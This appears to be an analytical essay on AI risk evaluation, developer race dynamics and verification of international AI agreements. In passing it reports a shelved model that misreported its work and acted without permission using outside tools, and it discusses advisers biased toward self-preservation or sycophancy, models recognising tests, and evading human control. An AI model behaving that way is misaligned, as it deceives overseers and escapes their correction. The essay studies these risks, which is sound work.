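Anthropic responded by screening about 481 million transcripts and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The search found nothing else as serious. No human team could have read that many transcripts. But the original mistake was in choosing which transcripts to search, and Anthropic noticed it only because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider.

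So far, outsiders get access when companies agree to give it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, isn't really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The lack of authority limits what METR's findings can achieve but doesn't make them less accurate. The social ties are more worrying for accuracy, and publishing the evidence would partly address that concern.

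A funder who wants better risk evaluation should probably start with new tests and with evaluators who have access. General reasoning tools are worth adding where volume is the problem, and forecasters could help estimate when a dangerous capability will arrive.

### Visible and hidden problems

METR was measuring a danger that people already suspected. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, worries more about dangers that decision-makers don't recognise. He calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can see or understand it, and "illegible" if they can't. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a legible problem, such as threatening users, remains unsolved, but they may well deploy one with an illegible problem, such as epistemic misalignment in an AI adviser.

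On this view, solving a visible problem can be harmful because it may remove the only obstacle to releasing a dangerous system. Suppose a planned system has a visible problem with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and an independent hidden problem with a 20% chance. Let *r* be the chance that leaders hold the system back while they can see an unsolved problem.

risk with both problems unsolved = (1 − *r*) × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = (1 − *r*) × 44%

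If someone solves the visible problem, the leaders deploy the system and the risk is 20%. If someone also exposes the hidden problem, the risk is (1 − *r*) × 20%.

| Chance that leaders wait (*r*) | Both unsolved | Visible problem solved | Visible problem solved and hidden one exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 22% | 20% | 10% |
| 0% | 44% | 20% | 20% |

In this example, solving the visible problem increases the risk if *r* is above about 55%. If leaders always wait, exposing the hidden problem reduces the risk as much as solving it would, and also lets other researchers start work on a solution. Many people already work on visible problems, so one more person may only bring deployment forward, whereas someone who exposes a hidden problem may be the first to do so. The example leaves out the benefits of deploying a good system, which would favour solving problems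 quickly.

Reasoning tools could plausibly help expose hidden problems. An AI might find an obscure flaw in a safety argument and explain it to a minister who would never read the original paper. If Dai is right, this could do more good than another improvement to a well-known technique.

A critic replied that leaders can't be relied on to wait, because people with the right incentives can be very good at not noticing obvious problems. The developer in the earlier example had a financial reason to avoid the test. If the critic is right, the world is closer to the bottom row of the table, where exposing a problem achieves nothing and solving one helps a lot.

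Recent events suggest that leaders sometimes wait, at least when their own company has measured a failure or suffered an embarrassing incident. OpenAI shelved a planned model in September 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after a series of misalignment incidents. These cases are weak evidence that leaders would wait because of a philosophical problem that has never shown up in a test, however well someone explained it.

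### Advisers that warn against their own successors

Ben Goldhaber hopes that AI itself could help people see the largest danger. He imagines AI systems that analyse policies, simulate their outcomes and advise decision-makers throughout society. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were likely, an adviser that reasoned well should notice this and recommend against it. People who trusted such advisers could then coordinate on a pause. Dai has described a similar possibility, in which AI systems conclude that they aren't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to improve themselves safely, and help humans stop.

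The proposal looks circular because people should rely on the warning only if the adviser is trustworthy, and making AI trustworthy is the unsolved problem the warning is about. Goldhaber himself says that developers have an incentive to train away any concerns an AI has about AI development, and that the adviser might be sycophantic. He compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves patients' health rather than their preferences and also has obligations to public health.

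The problem is only partly circular, because the adviser can be less capable than the system it warns about. Goldhaber assumes advisers that are powerful but not superhuman, and either somewhat aligned or carefully built as tools. Aligning these should be easier than aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger's good opinion of current models suggests that developers may already be fairly close to aligning such advisers, though METR's review is a reason to be less confident.

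A warning can also be informative when its source is only partly reliable. Suppose a developer has biased an adviser towards reassurance, so that it warns 40% of the time if an intelligence explosion would be dangerous and 5% of the time if it would be safe. Someone who starts out thinking danger is 50% likely should move to 89% after a warning, but only down to 39% after reassurance. This adviser's warnings therefore deserve much more weight than its reassurance, but a leader who wants to go ahead will be tempted to dismiss the warnings and trust the reassurance.

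An AI adviser could also be biased towards warning against an intelligence explosion. David Mannheim has pointed out that autonomous AI systems have an incentive not to create their own replacements, since a company discards each model once it has a better one. The advice could still be correct, but an AI that gave it to preserve itself would already be misaligned in a worrying way, and people would have reason to doubt its other advice.

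It is also unclear how much a warning from an AI adviser would add. According to Cotra, by September 2026 some researchers and industry leaders already believed the risk was urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. The adviser would have to persuade people whom these experts had not persuaded.

As practical starting points, Goldhaber suggests testing AI systems for the habits of reasoning that people want in a trusted adviser, and giving those systems a shared body of knowledge that people can inspect. The tests would be useful, but they would have the same weakness as alignment tests if a model could recognise them.

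#### Good judgement without greater capability

Dai raised a further difficulty with Goldhaber's proposal. AI systems learn much less from each piece of data than people do, and make up for it by training on far more. They can therefore become superhuman at games, mathematics and programming, where data or feedback is plentiful, while lagging behind in philosophy and long-range strategy. An adviser on the intelligence explosion would need to be good at both of these.

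Making AI as data-efficient as people might fix this, but it would probably also make AI much more capable in general and bring the danger closer. Dai asked whether AI could acquire good judgement in data-poor fields without becoming so much more capable. He also asked how, if it couldn't, to ensure that work on judgement didn't succeed before work in areas such as alignment was ready.

Goldhaber agreed that judgement would outpace general capability only if people changed how efficiently AI learns, invested heavily in data and feedback on reasoning that is hard to grade, or built extensive scaffolding to get better reasoning from models with uneven abilities. He thought the Future of Life Foundation's competition might produce prototypes of such scaffolding. He was also excited about collecting data, but had no ready examples of what that would look like.

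Finnveden's essay for Forethought gives some reason to think that data and scaffolding could work. He distinguishes using AI to understand the world, as in forecasting, policy and philosophy, from using it to build technology. Building usually has better feedback, more precise mathematical models, more specialised problems and less political bias to correct for, so criticism from policy analysts or practice at forecasting might improve understanding more than it improves building. Finnveden suspects that this would be good but isn't confident, and he admits exceptions to all four differences.

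Scaffolding seems the safest of Goldhaber's options because it leaves the underlying model unchanged. But it can only draw out judgement the model already has in some form, and a model that is bad at strategy may stay bad at it even if many copies of it debate a question. Collecting expert feedback could add judgement the model lacks, though philosophers and strategists disagree about what a good answer looks like. Neither option answers Dai's second question, because a team that found a way to give AI much better judgement would have no obvious reason to wait.

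Even sound advice might not reach everyone who needed it. Goldhaber worries that models with different attitudes to risk will advise different groups, so that some groups hold back while others race ahead. Groups that were willing to wait as long as they expected everyone else to wait would then have a reason to race too.

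## Competition between developers and when shared information slows a race

A believable warning that reached every frontier developer could slow some races but not others. Critics who think incentives are the bottleneck say that each developer gains by pressing on whatever it believes, so better information would only make the danger clearer to everyone. They are right about some races, and a small game shows which ones.

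### A race that information can stop

Two developers each choose between caution and racing. If both are cautious, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one races, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 2.

| One developer's payoff | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 5 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of the 4 they would each get if neither raced. Explaining the payoffs to them again won't help, because they are already choosing correctly.

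Now suppose that if one or both developers race, there is a 10% chance of an accident that lowers both developers' payoffs by 20. Each developer's expected payoff then falls by 2 unless both are cautious.

| One developer's payoff | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 4 | −2 |
| Racing | 3 | 0 |

Racing is no longer the better choice against a cautious rival, but it still is against a racing one, because the accident may happen anyway and a cautious developer would lose the market as well. This is now an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will show restraint too. If the rival is cautious with probability *p*, caution has an expected value of 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) and racing has an expected value of 3*p*, so caution is better when *p* is above 2/3.

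The developers have the same aims and powers in both tables. If the danger existed all along and they hadn't noticed it, learning about it would turn the first game into the second, so the obstacle was at least partly a problem of knowledge.

With a believed risk of *r*, a lone racer expects 5 − 20*r*, which is less than 4 if *r* is above 5%. The confidence that each developer then needs in its rival is

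*p* ≥ 2 / (1 + 20*r*)

| Believed risk of an accident | Confidence needed that the rival is cautious |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | No level below certainty is enough |
| 6% | 91% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 18% |

A forecast that raised both developers' estimates from 1% to 4% would not change what they did, even though it quadrupled the estimates. An increase from 6% to 20% would make both developers far easier to reassure.

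Each developer also has to know what the other believes. Suppose one has studied the evidence and puts the risk at 10%, but thinks there is only a 60% chance that its rival has studied it too. It assumes that an uninformed rival would race. Since 60% is below the 67% it needs to hold back, it races, and its rival may be racing for the same reason. Briefing each company in private would leave both racing, but publishing the same findings might lead them to hold back, because each would know the other had seen them.

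The example assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each racer instead added an independent 12% risk, joining a race would increase a developer's expected losses by about 2.1 and gain it only 2. Each developer would then do better by being cautious, whatever its rival did, and neither would need to trust the other.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's dominant strategy. It argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest because it sacrifices safety for speed, the prize may be smaller than people think, and racing makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, some governments are racing because they misjudge their own interests, and they could learn otherwise. The paper warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers in its tables beyond their order, and the same goes for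 the numbers here.

### When other people bear the loss

The discussion so far has assumed that each developer bears the full harm of an accident. Economists call a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision an externality, and AI creates many of them. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technological competition, starts from the observation that new technologies often bring private benefits and widely spread risks.

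Suppose a developer bears only a share *s* of the loss of 20. Even against a cautious rival, it then prefers caution only if the risk is above 5% / *s*. A developer that bears a quarter of the loss must believe the risk is above 20%, and one that bears a tenth must believe it is above 50%. A developer that bears less than a twentieth would race even if it were certain of an accident, so knowing the facts would not stop it, much as the test was worthless to the racing developer in the release example.

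Extinction is an odd case because the developer's own staff would die with everyone else. They would bear their own loss in full, but not the loss to the other eight billion people. So even if they understood the risk accurately, they might accept it for wealth or glory when nearly everyone else would refuse.

The outlook is more hopeful if the risk falls instead only on the developers that skip safety procedures, as in the AI race modelled in *To regulate or not* (2019). If the game worked this way, a cautious developer facing a racing rival would get 0, and it would get 2 − 20*r* by joining the race. Above a 10% risk, caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

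Many ordinary product faults mainly hurt the company that made the product. If an AI agent deletes customers' files, for example, its developer gets most of the blame and loses sales. But if a model helps someone engineer a pandemic, most of the harm falls on people who have never used it. We should therefore expect developers to respond more readily to test results that reveal the first problem than the second, even though the second is far worse.

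### Learning how far ahead a rival is

Forecasters and analysts can also tell developers how they stand against each other, and this kind of information can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the precipice*, the philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom and their co-author Carl Shulman gave the best-known version of the result. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, assume that every team already understands the danger. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is

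score = capability − safety

and the highest score wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, lists the three conditions it covers: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

Suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and each thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, the best choice for each is a safety level of 0.5, because a higher level would lose too many races and a lower one would make winning too dangerous. The chance of disaster is then 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team will give up all its safety for a chance to win, and the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead. That lead averages a third, the average gap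 between two random numbers from 0 to 1, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

| Teams | Value of a rival's safe win | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | Disaster risk if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | Half as much as one's own | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | Nothing | 67% | 75% |

Armstrong and colleagues found the same pattern more generally, that danger grows when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to each other, and when they know more about capabilities. In this example, making the two teams less hostile reduces the danger more than keeping them ignorant of capabilities does.

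The teams in the model know from the start exactly how risky each choice is, so none of this information is about the danger itself. The result is therefore a reason to be careful with leaderboards, but not a reason to hide risk evaluations from the teams.

Even information about capabilities doesn't always hurt. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They found that states may discover they are far apart and compete less, or discover they are close and compete harder. Both effects appear in the example with two hostile teams. A quarter of the time, the leader is more than 0.5 ahead, and knowing this lets it take more care than it would if it didn't know the gap. The rest of the time, knowing the gap makes it take less care.

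Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. Armstrong's race is as decisive as possible, since the smallest lead wins everything. Whether the race to advanced AI is like that is partly a factual question. If a forecaster could show that the company in second place would still have a good business, or that the country in second place would still be secure, racing would look less urgent to both sides.

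*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the worry about leaderboards. In its experiment with human players, those who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. The paper concludes that competition makes people take risks even when they don't underestimate them, because it changes what they stand to gain. The players' responses to each other suggest that a developer that can see its rival being cautious may be more cautious too, although the stakes in a laboratory game are much smaller than those a frontier company faces.

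*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which uses another formal model, finds that if the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up.

#### Secret progress

When developers have agreed to slow down, knowing about a rival's progress can have the opposite effect from the one Armstrong and colleagues found. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that hold each other to a slower pace but see what a rival has built internally only after a lag. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting because the cheating firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

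A simpler calculation shows why. In this version, the developers play the prisoner's dilemma every month, without the accident. Each is cautious until it discovers that the other is racing, and then races too. A developer that cheats gains 1 a month before discovery, because it gets 5 instead of 4, and loses 2 a month afterwards, because it gets 2 instead of 4. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if there is less than a one-in-three chance that the race will still be going when the rival finds out. If the race has a 10% chance of ending each month, a ten-month delay in discovery is short enough to deter cheating, but an eleven-month delay is too long.

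So information can sometimes make a difference in a prisoner's dilemma. Learning more about the danger wouldn't have helped these developers, but learning promptly what the others are doing lets them cooperate without any change in what they want. However, the race may end suddenly, and if one breakthrough could settle it, each developer has little to fear from being caught defecting.

A leader can also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but only for some sizes of gap between the two. The shared knowledge gives the laggard something to lose by breaking the pact, rather than correcting a mistaken belief.

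### Knowing where the danger starts

Experiments on climate cooperation offer better evidence about shared danger than the race models do, because real people play them for money. In one by Manfred Milinski's group, six students at a time started with €40 each and had ten rounds to pay a total of €120 into a common fund. If they fell short, they risked losing whatever they had kept.

| Chance of losing everything after missing the target | Groups that reached the target |
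|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | 5 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, giving nothing was the sensible choice, since an even share of the target cost €20 and the expected loss from missing it was at most €4. At 50%, a player who kept everything could expect the same €20 as one who paid an even share. The result at 90% is more worrying, because half the groups still failed even though everybody knew that the danger was serious and that paying made sense for the group.

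In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups contribute to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. Success was "virtually assured" when players knew the threshold, even if they didn't know how bad the disaster would be. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was, and so weren't sure how much effort would avert the disaster.

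In an invented example, ten countries each lose 30 if disaster strikes, and each unit of effort costs the country that makes it 1. If everyone knows that 100 units will prevent the disaster, each country can give 10. A country that gave nothing would leave the total short, saving 10 but losing 30, so it contributes. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes such an agreement as one that nature itself enforces.

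Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150 units, with every value equally likely. One more unit costs the country that provides it 1 and lowers the chance of disaster by a percentage point, which is worth 0.3 to that country and 3 to all ten together. Each country wants the others to contribute but loses by contributing itself, so uncertainty about the threshold has turned the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about the damage doesn't have this effect. If the threshold is known and the disaster might cost each country anything from 20 to 40, each still expects to lose 30 and still pays.

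Narrowing the range helps only once it is less than 30 units wide. If scientists know that the threshold lies between 90 and 110, another unit lowers the risk by five percentage points, which is worth 1.5 to the country that pays for it. Countries will then contribute, as long as they trust each other to get the total near 90. In later experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it (*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*).

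For AI, the threshold might be the level of capability at which a model could evade human control. A research programme that narrowed the range of estimates from 100 units to 50 might appear to have achieved nothing, even though a little more progress would make cooperation possible. This is a good reason to persist with risk evaluation, but it also implies that modestly better forecasts may not change anyone's behaviour.

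Related experiments found that cooperation suffered most when players didn't know even the probabilities of different thresholds, which is roughly the position of AI developers. Groups did better if members signalled early that they would pay a fair share. Players also cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none, which matters because the danger from AI may grow gradually, without a threshold. If there is a threshold, a confident estimate of it could tempt every developer to go right up to it, which would be disastrous if the estimate were slightly wrong.

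### What developers did in 2026

#### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic ran into much the same difficulty with real models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

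The main reason it gives is competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". A developer that pauses alone is in the position of the cautious developer in the game, which gets −2 when its rival races.

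But competition wasn't the only reason. Anthropic (2026) had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic took precautions itself but felt it had only a weak case for persuading others. It also blamed a political climate opposed to regulation, and said that a company may be unable to achieve some of the strictest security measures alone.

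The case therefore supports both sides. Better tests might have given Anthropic the argument it lacked, but nobody knows whether its competitors would have listened.

An appendix to the July version closely resembles a strategy for an assurance game. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such arguments, it promises to match their standard or wait until it can. Accurate information about rivals would therefore lead Anthropic to hold back, but Anthropic says it will often have too little information to tell whether either condition is met.

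The word "all" makes this hard to satisfy. In the game with a 10% risk, a developer needs to be 67% confident that its one rival won't race. If it has four rivals that decide independently, and one racer is enough to spoil the outcome, it has to be about 90% confident in each. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is level with Anthropic. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but doesn't commit to it.

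A company's stated reason also does not prove its motive, because a developer that simply wanted more revenue would blame its competitors too. The old promise was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

#### Staff who fear their own models

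*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November 2026, may be the most direct evidence that developers know about a danger and continue anyway. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, it reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

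That fear is a prediction, and the models in question were still unreleased. Mills also reports a different complaint, that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. Better information might change the minds of executives who are out of touch, but it won't change the minds of those who understand the danger and want the money. Anonymous staff can't easily tell which description fits someone several levels above them, and the most alarmed people are probably the most willing to talk to a reporter.

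Both companies disputed the implication that they would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Withholding a dangerous model from the public therefore gives only limited protection, because the developer can still use it to build the next one.

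#### The model that OpenAI shelved

The clearest case of a finding that changed a developer's plans is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the company had planned to launch the model in October. It was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor in two kinds of test. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it would push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar".

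OpenAI had strong competitors at the time and a launch date only days or weeks away. It still changed its plans because of the test results, without any new law or treaty. So competition doesn't always make developers ignore what they learn.

It is doubtful how far this case generalizes. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI itself would have borne much of the harm from releasing one. Information about faults like these should be the most likely to change a developer's decision. The decision is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model were excellent for customers and dangerous to everyone else. OpenAI may also have given up fairly little by abandoning the release, since it turned to improving the safety of later models that it expected to be even more capable. Zeff calls it a rare case of a major developer abandoning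 a release over safety, and nobody outside the companies can count the models they released despite a bad result.

#### A delay that investors liked

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's next model, after it found that its classifiers for catching misuse weren't yet good enough for a more capable system. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also limited its own employees' use of the model and might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The faults this time included help for malicious users, whose victims would mostly be outsiders, so the delay was a harder test of restraint than GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic acted without a binding promise from any competitor.

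It is still a delay of weeks rather than a halt. The essay that announced it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But Amodei wants companies and governments to slow the pace, and he thinks competition can help. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

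If this works, information changes the payoffs. In the game with a 10% risk, a developer gets −2 if it is cautious while its rival races, and 0 if it races too. If rewards from customers and recruits added more than 2 to the payoff for caution, the developer would be cautious whatever its rival did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence in order to gain this influence, and is drawing others into that race. He adds that job candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its competitors a false idea of what matters to recruits.

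*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that caution always costs a developer money. But shareholders may have taken the announcement to mean that Anthropic had built something unusually powerful, in which case they were responding to its position in the race.

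## Agreements and enforcement: what checking can supply and what needs power

Anthropic delayed its model by six weeks without a promise from any competitor. A halt lasting years would probably need promises between governments, and governments often fail to make deals that would leave both sides better off.

### Why bargains fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two rational governments would ever fight. War harms both sides, so both would do better to agree in advance on roughly the outcome they expect from fighting.

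Suppose North and South dispute a territory worth 100. A war would cost each side 10, and North would have a 60% chance of winning. North can expect 50 from fighting and South 30, so both would prefer any deal that gives North between 50 and 70.

Fearon finds two main reasons they might miss such a deal. One is that a side can have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If North has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90%, it expects 80 from war, but South still believes the chance is 60% and won't concede more than 70. North can tell South about the weapon, but South may not believe it, because North would have a motive to claim one even if it had none.

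The other reason is a commitment problem, which arises when a side cannot make a promise that it will still have reason to keep later. Suppose both sides know everything, including that South is growing and will have an 80% chance of winning in ten years. South could then insist on at least 70, leaving North with at most 30, whereas North expects 50 from fighting today. South might offer to let North keep 55 permanently. North would accept if it believed the promise, but South would have no reason to keep its word once it was stronger, and no higher authority could force it to.

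Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since the sides can usually add a payment or take turns. Even if only one country can win the race to superintelligence, as people sometimes say, two countries could agree to share what it produced if each trusted the winner to keep its word, so the obstacle is again a commitment problem. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's reasons, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as advanced AI approaches. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead is in North's position.

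Secret cheating is a different kind of hidden information from the strength and resolve Fearon had in mind, but fear of it can stop a deal in the same way. Verification can remove that fear. It helps with a commitment problem only if the side that breaks its promise then loses something. For example, North gains little from watching South's army grow if North can't respond.

### Why inspection is hard to accept

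Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the common explanation, fear of secret cheating, can't be the whole one, because a country can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. They ask why countries so often refuse.

In their model, one country might arm in secret and another might monitor it. A deal has to make honesty pay. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, that requires

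[*a* + *d*(1 − *a*)] × *R* ≥ *aG* − *k*

Here *a* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, after which everyone knows about it, and *d* is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *R* is the reward for keeping the deal, which a cheater loses when found out. *G* is the gain from succeeding, and *k* is the cost of trying.

Suppose an attempt costs 1, has a 10% chance of success and gains the cheat 100 if it succeeds. The right-hand side is then 9, and the detection rate the deal needs depends on the reward.

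| Reward for keeping the deal | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 60 | 6% |
| 20 | 39% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 5 | No rate is high enough |

In the upper rows, checking and rewards can partly replace each other. In the bottom row, the country cheats even if it is certain to be caught, so better checking doesn't prevent cheating.

The deal also has to be safe for the country being inspected. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman conclude that no deal will work if inspections reveal too much of this information, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side will endanger the other.

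Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. According to them, Iraq had nothing to hide but believed that the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because of Germany. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the largest warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

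Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are such an obstacle mainly because the other side won't accept inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. Their account explains why warships were different, which domestic politics alone would not.

AI could make the trade-off worse. An inspector in a data centre might learn a developer's training methods or copy a model's weights, the numbers that define it. A rival who got the weights would have the model. AI also has many civilian uses, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states want to limit military uses of a technology without giving up valuable civilian ones. The chips that run a hospital's software could also train a dangerous model, so inspectors can't just count chips as spies once counted battleships. They have to find out what the chips are computing,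 which is what the owner most wants to hide.

### Inspectors that report only pass or fail

Nuclear inspections already include precautions to keep inspectors from learning too much. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes host countries that search inspectors' equipment, escort them throughout a visit and cover missile warheads. It also quotes a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency that nobody has substantiated a leak of its inspection data since 1970. The agency is reporting on itself, but governments that suspected a leak would have had good reason to complain.

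Forethought suggests that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak. An AI inspector could report only the word "compliant" and then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw.

Sealed hardware is one way to build such an inspector. It runs an agreed program and keeps everyone, including the machine's owner, from seeing the data inside. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how this could protect both parties to a safety test. Both see the result, but the evaluator never sees the model, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them. Researchers have built a prototype with existing hardware.

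Training is harder to check than a finished model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer records digital fingerprints of its model at many points during training. The checker picks one stretch of training, loads the saved data into sealed hardware and confirms that the data match the fingerprints. The hardware then repeats that stretch, compares the results and outputs a pass or a fail. This can show that a declared training run happened as described, but it can't rule out a second run in an undeclared building.

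Even one-word answers can reveal a lot if there are enough of them. With twenty yes-or-no questions about the size of a model, a rival could identify the right answer from about a million possibilities, so the parties would have to agree on the questions as well as the hardware. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't hide the location of the data centre, which is useful to anyone planning to sabotage it.

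Both sides also have to trust whoever made the sealed hardware, which is hard for a country whose rival designs the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to avoid this by recording the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world. Later checks can use this record, but it doesn't show by itself that the owner followed the rules.

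Confidential processing could also help with Fearon's problem of private information. A neutral AI might take in North's and South's secret assessments of their own strength and propose a split without revealing either, so neither side would have to fear a leak. But North would still want to overstate its strength, so the AI would need some way to check what it was told.

### What is ready now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical methods weren't yet feasible, but that physical access to data centres could often substitute for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly rates physical inspection as usable today, though it is labour-intensive and can't be continuous. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding level of auditing, which adds hardware checks and constant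 monitoring for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

The trade-off makes this awkward because the method that is ready reveals the most, and those that would reveal the least still need work.

Sealed hardware is improving. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that running language models inside it is becoming practical, and cites a commercial Microsoft service. However, protecting a grant application from a curious official is much easier than protecting a frontier model from an intelligence service that has the machine in its own building.

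*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could start within about a year. They would establish whether exported chips are where they should be, whether their users are legitimate, and whether the computing serves a forbidden purpose. The same checks could later help monitor an international agreement. An exporting country can refuse to sell chips to a buyer who won't accept the checks, an advantage that treaty negotiators usually lack.

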